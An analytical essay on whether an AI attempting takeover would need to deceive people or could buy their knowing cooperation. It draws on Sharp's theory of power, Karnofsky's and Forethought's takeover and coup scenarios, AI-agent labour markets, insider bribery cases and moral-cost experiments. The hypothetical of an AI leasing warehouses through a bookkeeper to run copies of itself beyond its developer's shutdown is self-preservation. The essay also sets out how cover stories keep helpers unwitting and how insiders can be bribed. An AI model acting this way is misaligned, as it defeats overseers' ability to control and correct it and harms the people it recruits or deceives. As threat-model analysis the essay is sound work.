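# Whether an AI Would Need to Deceive People or Could Buy Their Knowing Cooperation

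## Why the question arises and what counts as knowing help

An AI system is a computer program. It can write, plan, move money and talk to people, but to carry a parcel, wire a building or guard a door, it needs a machine it controls or a person willing to act for it. Writers on AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems seize power from humanity and keep it, therefore have to explain how such a system would find helpers. One explanation is that it would deceive people about its plan, since anyone who knew about the plan and thought it wrong or dangerous could refuse to help.

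The obvious reply is that deception is unnecessary, since people knowingly do ugly things for money, for a cause, or because someone in authority told them to. If an AI could get all the help it needed that way, its skill at lying would hardly matter to a takeover, and efforts to make it honest would do little to prevent one. This reply concerns knowing (or witting) cooperation, which is help from someone who knows what the act does and whose purpose it serves. Help from someone who is ignorant of these things, or believes a lie about them, is unwitting cooperation.

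### Rulers and the people who obey them

The problem of needing other people's help is much older than computers. Gene Sharp, a political theorist who studied nonviolent resistance for decades, built his account of power on it. A ruler alone has only one person's strength, so the rest of his power must come from outside him. In *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, an abridgement of his 1973 study, Sharp (2013) lists six sources of that power: authority, meaning people's acceptance that the ruler has a right to command; the number of people who help; their skills and knowledge; intangible factors such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology; material resources; and sanctions, the punishments a ruler can inflict. All six depend on cooperation, including sanctions, since someone has to make the arrests.

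People who stop cooperating therefore cut off a ruler's power at its source. Sharp's *Social Power and Political Freedom* (online edition, 2016) includes the ruler's paid "helpers" and agents among those who can withdraw their cooperation. Brian Martin's review, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, labels this a consent theory, where consent covers passive acquiescence as well as active support. Brute force does not solve the ruler's problem, because although guards can drag a man to prison or take his money, most of what rulers want requires somebody to do something. Sharp remarks that "the ditch remains undug" if soldiers shoot the men who refuse to dig it.

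The theory seems to fit an AI ruler even better than a human dictator, because the AI has no hands of its own.

Sharp's own account of obedience shows why deception is an answer to him. He gives seven reasons why people obey: habit, fear of punishment, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference, and lack of self-confidence. For officials and agents, he stresses obligation and self-interest. Deceit is not on the list and would not fit there, because he argues that each reason has to work through the will of the person who obeys. She considers the command and goes along with it. Someone who has been deceived never considers the real command; she agrees to a different, harmless act, and the harmful one happens anyway. Sharp also reports Gandhi's view that before people can withdraw cooperation they need to recognise, among other things, that their own assistance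 keeps the regime going, and a good lie prevents them from recognising this.

If an AI could easily get people to help knowingly, though, it would not need to deceive them. Recruiters appeal to self-interest when they offer wages and to moral obligation when they invoke a cause, and Sharp expects rulers who are losing obedience to try larger rewards as well as harsher punishments. The theory establishes only that people could refuse.

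Sharp also writes in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that effective noncooperation must be widespread, that people must keep it up under repression, and that they need independent organisations, since a ruler can deal with unorganised subjects one at a time. Strangers recruited online are therefore unlikely to stop an AI by refusing. If a thousand people turn down a delivery job and the next one accepts, the parcel still arrives. Each of them is a replaceable worker, someone whose task many others could do. But a technician with the keys to a particular data centre may be a key position-holder, someone whose access or office the task requires and whom few others could replace. That technician can stop a plan alone. Sharp was thinking of whole populations, whereas an AI that needs only a few tasks done would be vulnerable to refusal on some of them and barely affected by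 it on others.

### The argument and its two readings

The case for thinking deception unimportant runs as follows.

1. For the tasks that matter, the AI needs people to act for it.
2. People can refuse.
3. Deception gets round refusal, because people do not withhold help that they do not know they are giving.
4. Knowing help is cheap for the tasks that matter.
5. So an AI's power to deceive makes little difference to what it can get done.

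The argument that an AI would not need to deceive people depends almost entirely on the claim that knowing help is easy to buy. In its weak form, the claim is that some people would do some of the tasks knowing what they were helping with. This is almost certainly true, since there are billions of people to ask and a single contract killer or official who sells secrets is enough to prove it. In its strong form, the claim is that enough of the right people would do the tasks reliably, for long enough, and secretly where the plan needs secrecy. The conclusion requires the strong form, so examples that support only the weak form do not establish it.

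How much the readings differ depends on the task. A plan that needs one parcel carried across a city once needs only one willing courier, so the weak reading is enough. But if a plan needs a power company's chief engineer to cooperate for two years, willing engineers at other companies don't help.

The numbered list also implies a comparison between an AI that never lies and one that lies freely. If deception makes little difference, the two should do about equally well. Showing that the honest AI could recruit somebody doesn't establish this, because even if knowing help is cheap, lies might be cheaper, or might produce help that lasts longer and leaks less. Likewise, evidence that an AI can fool people does not show that it gained anything by fooling them, because some of them might have agreed to help if told the truth.

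### What a helper may know

A helper may or may not know each of four things: that the employer is an AI, what the act does, whom it harms, and what final aim it serves. A helper can easily know some of these without knowing the others.

Suppose an AI e-mails a part-time bookkeeper and offers him $4,000 to lease a small warehouse in his own name, take delivery of forty computers, plug them in and pay the electricity bill every month. The AI plans to run copies of itself on those computers so that its developer can no longer shut it down.

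If the bookkeeper knows none of this, he supposes that a small software firm needs space, and he asks the usual pay for a dull job. If he learns only that the employer is an AI, he may not care, since AI agents already hire people for errands through an online marketplace and he can still believe that the warehouse serves some ordinary business. He could instead learn that the act keeps a system running after its owner has ordered a shutdown, and still be wrong about the employer, perhaps imagining a disgruntled engineer. He could also know what the act does without knowing whom it harms. The developer loses control of its system, but if the AI has been paying for its computers by extorting hospitals, patients suffer too, and he doesn't know that if he thinks he is only annoying a rich company. Finally, he may not know that the warehouse is one of several dozen that the AI means to use to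 take power from human governments.

Only someone who knows all four facts is a fully knowing helper. Someone who knows only some of them is a partly informed helper, as most people a careful AI recruited would presumably be.

Each disclosure may change the bookkeeper's reservation price, the lowest payment for which he would do the job, but we shouldn't expect each one to change it by the same amount. One person may not care about any of the disclosures until he hears about the hospitals. Another may refuse to work for a machine on any terms. For a few people, the last disclosure would lower the price, even to the point of leasing the warehouse for nothing, because they would like to see an AI in charge.

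An experiment in which people knowingly hurt a stranger for pay shows whether they will do harm when they know what they are doing and to whom, but not what they would do for an employer they knew to be an AI, or for an aim they understood and hated.

An AI can also get unwitting help without lying. The bookkeeper may never ask what the computers are for, in which case the AI has not strictly deceived him, and saying nothing took no skill. If people are generally incurious about who employs them and why, an AI's talent for deception might indeed make little difference, but for a different reason from the one in the numbered argument. Even if knowing help were expensive, the AI would not need to lie as long as silence worked. Some helpers fall between knowing and unwitting because they half suspect the truth and prefer not to find out, and the law has had to make rules for them.

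### Lies, threats and promises

Writers on AI takeover have tended to list the ways an AI could get human help without assessing how much each contributes. One example is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022), which argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity by sheer number. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Because people could switch off the servers, the copies would need property beyond the reach of a shutdown, and he suggests they might recruit human allies to get it. He lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and "genuine promises" together as ways to recruit them.

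In his account, the AIs would give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names. Because humans would officially own the site, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. The AIs might also use threats to recruit people in key positions, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Later, humans who are "unwitting, or allied" might build robots with hidden back doors through which the AIs could take control.

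Karnofsky wanted to show that an AI could be harmful without a body, and a list of ways it could gain human allies is enough for that. Several of the methods listed don't involve deception, which gives some support to the view that deception is unnecessary. But the essay doesn't estimate how many allies each method would bring in or how long they would stay, and Karnofsky himself calls the details speculative.

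The four kinds of knowledge help distinguish the items on the list. Deception means deliberately keeping the ally ignorant of something. A threatened ally need not know much either, since a blackmailer can demand a signature without explaining what it is for. In Karnofsky's version of the promise, by contrast, the AIs tell the recruit that they are "probably going to end up in charge somehow" and will treat her better when they do. Nobody can accept that offer without knowing that the employer is an AI and, roughly, what it is after. This makes the promise the clearest case of knowing cooperation on the list. It may also be the hardest to make work, because it must be a credible commitment, meaning that the recruit has reason to believe the AI will keep it. By the time the reward is due, the AI will be in charge and the recruit will have no court to enforce the promise. Paying cash in advance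 avoids this problem.

An AI might also have reasons to prefer open dealing to coercion. Bales's philosophical paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* points out that an AI could direct human labour by growing rich and hiring people, and that this need not make their daily lives worse. People retaliate against force, and they may try to shut the system down, using whatever other AI systems they still control. But Bales is comparing trade with force, and trade doesn't have the same advantage over lying, because a lie also provokes no retaliation as long as people believe it.

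### What would make knowing help easy to buy

One test of whether help is "cheap" is whether the AI can pay the people it needs their reservation prices, the least they would accept for helping. This may be the smallest obstacle for an AI that earns as much as Karnofsky imagines, except with people who would not help for any amount.

A separate test is whether enough people would knowingly help carry out the plan at a price the AI can pay, and whether they include people in key positions. A plan that needs a chief engineer can't succeed with couriers alone, however many are willing.

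Another consideration is reliability, or whether people do what they were paid to do. Defection covers quitting, shirking, reporting the scheme and changing sides. Sharp argues that assistants who no longer accept a ruler's authority may carry out orders badly without openly refusing them, and that rulers need more than reluctant outward compliance. Reliability is harder to secure over longer periods because people have more chances to defect. Someone who carries a parcel has an afternoon to reconsider, while a bookkeeper who pays the electricity bill can reconsider every month.

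The last test is whether the help can be kept secret for as long as the plan requires from people who would stop it. Some tasks don't need secrecy; for example, a company that openly used AI to run its business could openly hire people to repair its roof.

A plan can pass one of these tests in a way that makes it fail another. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in twenty would lease the warehouse in full knowledge of the plan. An AI that wanted ten such warehouses would have to ask about two hundred people. It would get its ten helpers at a modest price, but about a hundred and ninety others would have heard the plan and refused, and any of them could call the police. If it had told all two hundred the story about the software firm instead, those who declined would have had nothing to report unless they saw through it. The AI could reduce the danger by choosing more carefully whom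 to ask, or by revealing the plan a little at a time. But the second approach relies on partly informed helpers, so the AI would no longer simply be buying knowing help.

So the claim that knowing help is cheap for the tasks that matter has to be about help that passes whichever of these tests apply to the task. Hardly any apply to a one-off public errand, while all of them apply to a long conspiracy that depends on particular officials.

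### When nobody's help is needed

The question assumes that the AI still needs people, which is a safe assumption for now. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would destroy the system that sustains it, since people run the power grid and make the chips. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce this risk to the AI but not remove it, because the AI would also need the skills to do people's work and would have to test them before relying on them to survive.

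Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines what happens when machines can do the work. It starts from almost the same premise as Sharp, that even dictators rely on others, because armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Sufficiently advanced AI removes this dependence, because a leader could replace all these people with systems loyal to him alone. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force, since machines could do the strikers' jobs, and he would no longer need even the supporters who had helped him into office. Secrecy would also be easier, because AI could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 as production grows, which would leave little reason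 to pay a person for the same labour.

Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with human usurpers, but their reasoning also applies to an AI acting for itself and to ordinary government. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that a state that relies on taxes on AI will have less reason to attend to its citizens, and compares it to states that rely on oil. The comparison is rough (the paper wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty"), but the mechanism is Sharp's in reverse, since a ruler who doesn't need people's cooperation loses nothing when they withdraw it.

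Replacing soldiers with robots deals with refusal more thoroughly than deceiving them does, since deceived soldiers may find out the truth and go home. Robot soldiers will refuse only if their makers have built them to. As one precaution, Forethought recommends building AI systems that obey the law and will not assist a coup.

How soon this might happen is disputed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, has proposed the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep multiplying if every human died. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she called it more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less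 than a 10% chance that it happens within twenty and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does.

Much of their disagreement is about robots' physical abilities. Lee doubts that today's robots come near the human hand in dexterity, or the human body in durability and cost of repair, and he thinks chip factories depend on know-how that nobody has written down. Cotra suspects that robots lack good brains more than good bodies. She expects their brains to improve quickly, and she expects the profits from making more chips to drive automation in the factories. Her *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) defines "adequacy" as the point where machines can just barely produce something in a sector with no people in it. It says that no major sector of the economy has ever reached this point, so removing the people would reduce output to zero.

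The number of people an AI needs will matter well before it reaches zero. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI is strong enough to control people and still gains from their labour, but he concedes that there may be no such zone, since a system that strong might have no use for people. The zone for buying or deceiving people must be wider, because hiring a courier takes far less power than ruling a country, and an AI could be excellent at planning but unable to do physical work itself.

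Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. Almost all of them are doing their jobs in power stations, mines and factories, and an AI could hardly tell that many people about a secret plan. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or "willing defectors" would become very important to takeover scenarios. Lee thinks thousands is far too low, because the work is scattered and a person needed at a mine in Chile has to be in Chile. He accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots can replace people, by directing humans who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it tells them. Those people would know the AI was giving the orders. Lee doesn't think they would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't.

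## What money buys from people who know what they are doing

Money is the obvious way to get knowing help, because it works on people who don't share the payer's aims. The helper only needs to believe that the payment will arrive, and an AI can remove that doubt by paying in advance. How much knowing help an AI could buy depends on how much people charge to do things they think are wrong or risky, and on whose help it needs.

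### The lowest price a person will take

An economist would treat the decision as a sum. Someone considering a shady errand compares the pay with everything the errand would cost her, including effort, a bad conscience and the risk of punishment. Let *w* be the pay, *e* the value she puts on her time and effort, *m* the moral cost (the least she would take for the bad conscience alone), *p* her estimate of the chance of getting caught, and *L* what getting caught would cost her. She accepts when

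*w* > *e* + *m* + *pL*

The right-hand side is her reservation price.

Suppose a stranger offers a woman $100 to collect a package and leave it in a locker, and she can tell from the instructions that it contains stolen bank cards. The errand takes an hour, which she values at $20. She thinks there is a 2% chance that the police will catch her, which would cost her $2,000 in fines and lost work, so the risk has an expected cost of $40. Her time and the risk add up to $60, so she will accept if her moral cost is below $40. Someone who would not handle stolen cards for any sum has an infinite moral cost.

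If the stranger tells her that the package holds birthday presents, she will do the job for anything over $20, because she no longer counts the moral cost or the risk. She still runs the risk without knowing it. If her moral cost was $30, the lie has cut her price from $90 to $20, but an AI with money to spare would hardly notice the $70 saving. A lie matters more with the man who would never touch stolen cards, because it gets help that no payment would have bought. So the value of deception depends largely on whether the people an AI needs would knowingly help for enough money or would refuse any amount.

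For an errand that anybody can do, the AI can ignore the people who would refuse any amount of money. If 1% of people would do it for $100, an AI that can reach 10,000 people can hire 100 of them for $10,000. The other 9,900 matter only because they have seen the offer and might report it. If one in a thousand of them calls the police, the police will get about ten calls.

If the task needs one of five named engineers, then at the same 1% rate, the chance that at least one is willing is only 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The AI would need 69 such engineers to have an even chance of finding a willing one. To get an even chance with only five, it would have to raise its offer until about 13% of engineers would agree.

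The 1% is invented, and it is probably too high for engineers at the same $100, since they have more to lose than most people who run errands. An engineer who earns $150,000 a year and sees a 5% chance of losing three years' pay would want $22,500 for that risk alone, even if she had no moral objection. Treating the five as independent is also doubtful, because the same employer screened them all and a grievance that makes one of them willing may affect the others.

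### A market for errands

An AI can already look for the willing 1% on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. The site lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) search for people by skill, place and hourly rate, post tasks, and pay for the work. It holds the payment until the worker supplies proof of the work.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 listings that were publicly visible on February 20. A single listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and together they offered 12,049 places. Apart from two joke listings at around $1 million, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, though people can use those channels too. Several of the accounts behind these listings posted new tasks less than a minute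 apart, which suggests automation.

Two coders read every listing and sorted the abusive ones into six classes:

- creating batches of accounts on other companies' services
- impersonating someone at work or in job interviews
- scouting places and checking facts about people and organisations
- faking interest on social media
- helping to get round login codes
- exploiting referral bonuses

The paper's class totals add up to 35 abusive listings, but its test of screening rules includes 51, so between one in nine and one in six listings were abusive.

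Some of these listings were openly dubious. One offered $60 an hour to a native English speaker who would pose as another person in interviews and daily meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times", and a related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications. A request for help with login codes drew 79 and one for new e-mail accounts drew 87, while the median listing drew 29. A handful of listings is weak evidence, applying takes little effort, and people who offered to open an e-mail account may have seen no harm in it. Still, listings like these evidently attracted plenty of applicants despite being openly dubious.

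Far more people applied to the listings than were hired. Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications in their text, but their table of applications by channel adds up to 29,953. They also say that 295 of the 303 listings were wholly or partly filled, which can't be right, since 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. Their breakdown shows that 295 is the number of worker places filled, or about 2.4% of the places on offer. Another of their tables gives a fill rate of 0.8%.

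The shortage of work has lasted. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reported in March that more than 590,000 registered workers were competing for 11,300 tasks, which the site calls "bounties". The 11,300 probably counts openings for workers rather than listings, so there would be far fewer separate tasks. One of the founders told her that people had completed about 5,500 jobs, fewer than one for every hundred people registered. According to the founder's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the site reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of its launch. That is a poor measure of what AIs were paying for labour, because the site also sells workers a $9.99 monthly subscription for a verified account.

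Many of the tasks that did exist were advertising. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour, heard from no bots, and began applying for tasks. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Futurism found that the site's typical job had become holding up a sign in public, mostly to advertise that an AI had hired someone to do so.

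People have kept signing up anyway. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's count as more than 776,000 in July, and RentAHuman's home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles. These are the company's own numbers, and creating a free profile doesn't commit anyone to anything, let alone a crime. But they suggest that many people don't mind the idea of working for a machine, which is what the site advertises.

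In practice, workers could not tell whether they were working for an AI. The site's data labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 listings in February, including all 99 that had come through software. Workers also saw only their instructions, not what the results were for. Of the four things a helper may know, they reliably learned only the act, and all they knew about the employer was that it might be an AI. So the $25 median is a price for partly informed help. It is also the price posters offered, which may be higher than what workers received. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a task following an Instagram page, followed the page, sent a screenshot as proof, and never heard back.

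### Proof of work

An AI that hires a stranger has to find out whether he did the job. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined how much proof job posters ask for. He collected 981 listings on May 31: 980 from RentAHuman, one from a rival market, and none from a second rival. After he removed advertisements and offers of services, 779 tasks remained.

Almost half of the tasks (48.5%) required physical action. Posters asked for a photograph in 37.1%, evidence of the worker's identity in 30.9%, and a video in 26.6%. About a fifth required the worker to provide work or evidence on several occasions. YeckehZaare combined these demands into a score from 0 to 5, where a higher score means more demands or more revealing ones, and 56.2% of the tasks scored 4 or 5. He chose the scale himself and didn't ask workers how they felt about the demands, so the score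 measures what the listings required, not how much anybody suffered. Tasks from accounts labelled as agents or bots required physical action more often than those from accounts labelled human (75% against 44.7%), but the agent and bot accounts posted only 72 tasks, under 20 names, and he treats the difference as a hypothesis.

All this proof lets an AI hire strangers. If it receives a photograph of the package in the locker, it doesn't need to know the courier or trust him. But the same evidence would also be useful to a detective. A worker who sends a photograph and his identity card has given a record of his part in the scheme to someone he knows nothing about. If he understands what he is doing, this should raise his estimate of *p* and therefore his price, whereas a courier who thinks the package is harmless has no such reason to charge more.

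### Where the money comes from

An AI needs money to hire people, and in 2026 some AI agents tried to raise it by asking for it. They came from iLands, a platform where people create agents that look for paid work online. The agents spend their earnings on tokens, the units of computing they need to keep running.

The agents were mostly open in their emails about being AI. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen emails in six weeks with subject lines identifying the sender as an AI agent. One agent, Yun, wrote that it was trying to earn its first $20 and that its service had received no orders in 26 days. Its profile picture appeared to show a child. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes over a dozen pitches in three days, most of them offering research for about $25 to a freelance writer who does his own research for a living. Jeff Sebo,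 a philosopher who writes about AI welfare, told Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, that he had received about 40 emails in a week, most of them attempts to get money in one way or another. The founder of iLands apologised to Sebo and said nobody at the company had directed the emails.

Few people paid the agents on iLands. The company reported 77,508 active agents on its website in October, and the earnings it chose to feature included $20 for a game adventure, $25 for a history of a railway tunnel, $100 for the rights to two songs and $105 for improving a business's visibility online. At $25 a job, an agent would need 400 jobs to raise the $10,000 needed to pay for a hundred shady errands.

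The episode suggests that people treat an AI that offers money very differently from one that asks for it. Hundreds of thousands of people have volunteered to take an AI's money, but people mostly ignored the agents that asked for $20. This doesn't show that AI systems can't make money, because the agents were offering things that the recipients didn't want or could get free from a chatbot, and a more capable system might sell software, trade or steal.

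Money isn't quite enough either, because the AI has to get it to people. In the JURIST commentary, an Iranian lawyer who signed up for RentAHuman points out that an AI agent is not a legal person and that the site pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Somebody therefore has to own the account. When the lawyer registered, he learned from the site that its tasks weren't available in Iran. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these obstacles, and Becher lists it among the site's payment methods. Even so, an AI without money or an account of its own may need help from one person before it can pay others.

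### What a bad conscience costs

The listings don't separate moral reluctance from effort and risk, and it is rarely clear what the applicants understood. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech removed most of these uncertainties in an experiment reported in *Morals and Markets* (2013). They offered people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. If participants took the money, the experimenters gassed a healthy young mouse, and if they refused, the mouse lived out its life at the experimenters' expense. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, so the study saved many of them. The participants knew what the choice meant, and it took no effort and carried no risk of punishment.

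When people decided alone, about 46% took the €10. Falk and Szech then put other people into markets, where a "seller" had charge of a mouse and a "buyer" had €20 to divide with the seller. If the two agreed on a price, they kept the money and the mouse died. With one buyer and one seller, about 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. With seven buyers and nine sellers, about 76% did, and prices fell as trading went on. The experimenters would have had to offer people deciding alone close to €50 to get a similar share to agree.

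Later work has challenged Falk and Szech's conclusion that markets erode moral values. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the gap between individual choices and markets, but noticed that traders had many rounds in which to give in, while people deciding alone had chosen only once. When they let people choose repeatedly without a market, their moral restraint wore away too. The researchers concluded that repetition caused the change, and that neither their data nor Falk and Szech's supports the claim about markets.

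The finding about repetition is more useful to a would-be employer, because asking someone again doesn't require a market. A person who turns down a task on Monday might accept it on Thursday at the same price. But asking again is risky if the first request led her to go to the police.

In a follow-up, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber put people in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member chose the money. More people chose it than when each decided the fate of a single mouse. In a group like this, a person can tell herself that somebody else will probably take the money, so her refusal would save nothing. Workers on a site with hundreds of applicants for a task are in much the same position. A large pool helps the employer because it contains more people who will accept little money, and it may also lower the pay required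 by people who would have hesitated if everything had depended on them.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to harming people. In an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making* (2014), people chose between more money with more painful electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks went either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. On average, people gave up about twice as much money to spare the stranger a shock as to spare themselves one. That is reassuring about their motives, but the amounts were well under a pound per shock, so a modest payment was enough for many of them to accept more pain for the stranger.

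Both experiments took place in laboratories with a university's backing. The harm was limited, and participants could reasonably suppose that somebody responsible had approved the procedure. People working for an anonymous employer on the internet can't assume this, and the police may be looking for that employer. I expect the price of a mouse or a shock to be far below the price of helping to kill a person, but nobody has run an experiment that could measure the latter.

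### When an offer of money backfires

A higher offer sometimes fails to make a person more willing, contrary to what the formula assumes. The best-known evidence is a Swiss study of nuclear waste. In 1993 the village of Wolfenschiessen was a possible site for a radioactive waste store, and the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of the area. As they report in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), 50.8% said they would accept the store. Support fell to 24.6% when the interviewers repeated the question and added that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the community.

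The interviewers offered between $2,175 and $6,525 per person per year, depending on the resident. When they raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person accepted. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered whether people had taken the money as a sign that the store was more dangerous than they had thought, but only about 6% of respondents agreed that it was. They think many residents had been willing to accept the store out of civic duty, and that offering payment weakened this motive by making acceptance a sale, an effect economists call crowding out.

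A resident who turns down imaginary money in a survey might accept real money, but Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar in actual behaviour. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Israeli school pupils who went door to door for charity collected less when they received 1% of the takings than when they received nothing. Pupils who received 10% collected more than those who received 1%, but no more than the unpaid volunteers.

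Crowding out happens only when people already have a motive that money can displace. The villagers felt a civic duty to accept the waste, since it had to go somewhere and their country had produced it. Nobody feels a civic duty to move stolen bank cards, so paying someone to do it displaces nothing. The effect should matter more to an AI that has sympathisers. Someone who would lease a warehouse for free because she thinks AI systems deserve their freedom might be offended by an offer of $4,000, or might start to think of the lease as a job and ask whether it pays enough.

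A large payment can also signal to people that a job is risky. Cynthia Cryder and colleagues, in *Informative Inducement* (2010), found that people judged a research study to be riskier when it paid more, and spent longer looking at the information about its risks. An AI that claims to be sending birthday presents therefore can't offer $5,000 for the delivery, because the fee would expose the lie. It has to pay what an ordinary errand pays, but an employer who admits that the package is illegal can offer as much as it likes.

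### What insiders cost

Almost anyone with a phone can run errands, but many of the things an AI might want require a login. Criminals have been buying access to such things for years.

In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed a small group of overseas support staff to copy customer records. The company told the attorney general of Maine that the theft affected 69,461 people and had begun the previous December. Some of the staff worked in India for a contractor, TaskUs. According to a lawsuit filed by customers, one of them received $200 for each photograph she took of a customer's account. *Fortune* reported that such workers earned $500 to $700 a month, so a single photograph could have been worth more than a week's wages. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information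 leading to their arrest, and estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

The bribes were tiny compared with the damage, which supports the view that knowing help is cheap, but other features of the case complicate that view. The staff had valuable access but were replaceable, because many colleagues had the same access and the criminals could approach one after another until somebody agreed. The scheme also did not stay secret. Coinbase said that in the months before the ransom demand its security systems had caught staff looking at records without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them.

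Third, the criminals still had to deceive customers to get their money. The support staff they bribed could see names, addresses, pictures of identity documents and account balances, but they had no passwords and could not move anyone's money. The criminals therefore used the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. Bribing the customers would have been pointless, because they would not knowingly have handed over their savings for a smaller sum.

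An insider with more access can be just as cheap to bribe. In July 2025 police in São Paulo arrested an employee of C&M Software, a company that connects Brazilian banks to the country's instant payment system. He told them he had sold his login for 5,000 reais, a little under $1,000, and had later received another 10,000 for carrying out instructions on the company's computers. Thieves used the access to take roughly $140 million, and the police caught him within days of the theft. He was much closer to a key position-holder than a call-centre worker is.

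A much larger bribe failed in 2020. A Russian man offered an employee of Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million, a thousand times the Brazilian's first payment, to plant malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, Tesla told the FBI, and the FBI arrested the recruiter.

We can't estimate from these cases what share of insiders would take a bribe. Companies and police publicise bribes that led to disasters, but most refusals never become news, and successful bribes can stay hidden. The cases do show that an insider's price is hard to guess from the value of his access. An AI that wanted a particular person's help would have to ask to find out his price, and it might not get a second chance if it asked the wrong person.

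### Tasks that suit payment

Payment works best when the AI can check the result before paying or soon afterwards, and can hire somebody else if the first person fails. Examples include delivering a package, photographing a building, opening an account and copying a customer's record. In the Coinbase case, the photograph contained the stolen data and also proved that the job had been done. For tasks like these, an AI with a modest income could probably afford to pay people who know what they are doing instead of lying to them, at least if it doesn't mind some of the people it approaches telling others. Lying would still lower the price and mean fewer conversations that alarm people.

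Longer jobs are harder to buy. Take the bookkeeper who leases a warehouse for $4,000, and suppose he knows what it is for. The AI can tell whether he has plugged in the computers and paid the electricity bill, because the computers come online and stay online. It can pay him monthly and stop if he stops. But it also needs him to keep quiet, and he can't prove that he has. He could report the scheme in the first week and go on collecting his pay while the police watch the building. A bigger salary would give him more to lose by talking, but the AI still couldn't see whether he had talked.

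A bookkeeper who believes he works for a small software firm can't betray the plan in the same way, because he doesn't know it exists. He might still mention his odd job to a friend who works out what is going on, but the AI doesn't have to rely on his loyalty or pay him extra to keep quiet.

Payment works least well when a task depends on one person who would refuse any amount, or whose price the AI can discover only by revealing what it wants. A larger offer may reveal even more, because an employee offered $1 million can infer how much damage somebody expects to do. In these cases, an AI that could not lie would have to get the same result another way or find a reason other than money for the person to agree.

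## How far people obey an authority, and what they knew when they did

People may follow an order from someone in charge even when they get no extra money for it. The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, who tested in 1961 and 1962 whether ordinary people would hurt a stranger because a scientist told them to. So many obeyed that his experiments are now commonly cited as proof that people will do terrible things on command. If people will knowingly do harm when told to, an AI in a position to give orders would have little need to lie. Whether the experiments show this depends on what Milgram's participants thought they were doing, and psychologists still disagree about that.

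### Milgram's procedure

Milgram advertised for volunteers to take part in a study of memory and learning, and paid them for turning up, whatever happened afterwards. Each volunteer met an experimenter in a lab coat and a man who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The volunteer and this man drew slips to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner". Both slips said "teacher", so the real volunteer always got that job.

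The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and gave the teacher a mild shock to show what it felt like. He then sat the teacher at a generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only with Xs. The teacher read out a word and four possible partners for it, and the learner pressed a button to choose one. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch up, though the learner never actually received a shock.

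When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four prompts in a fixed order. He first asked the teacher to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice; you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. If the teacher asked whether the learner might be injured, the experimenter said that the shocks could be painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

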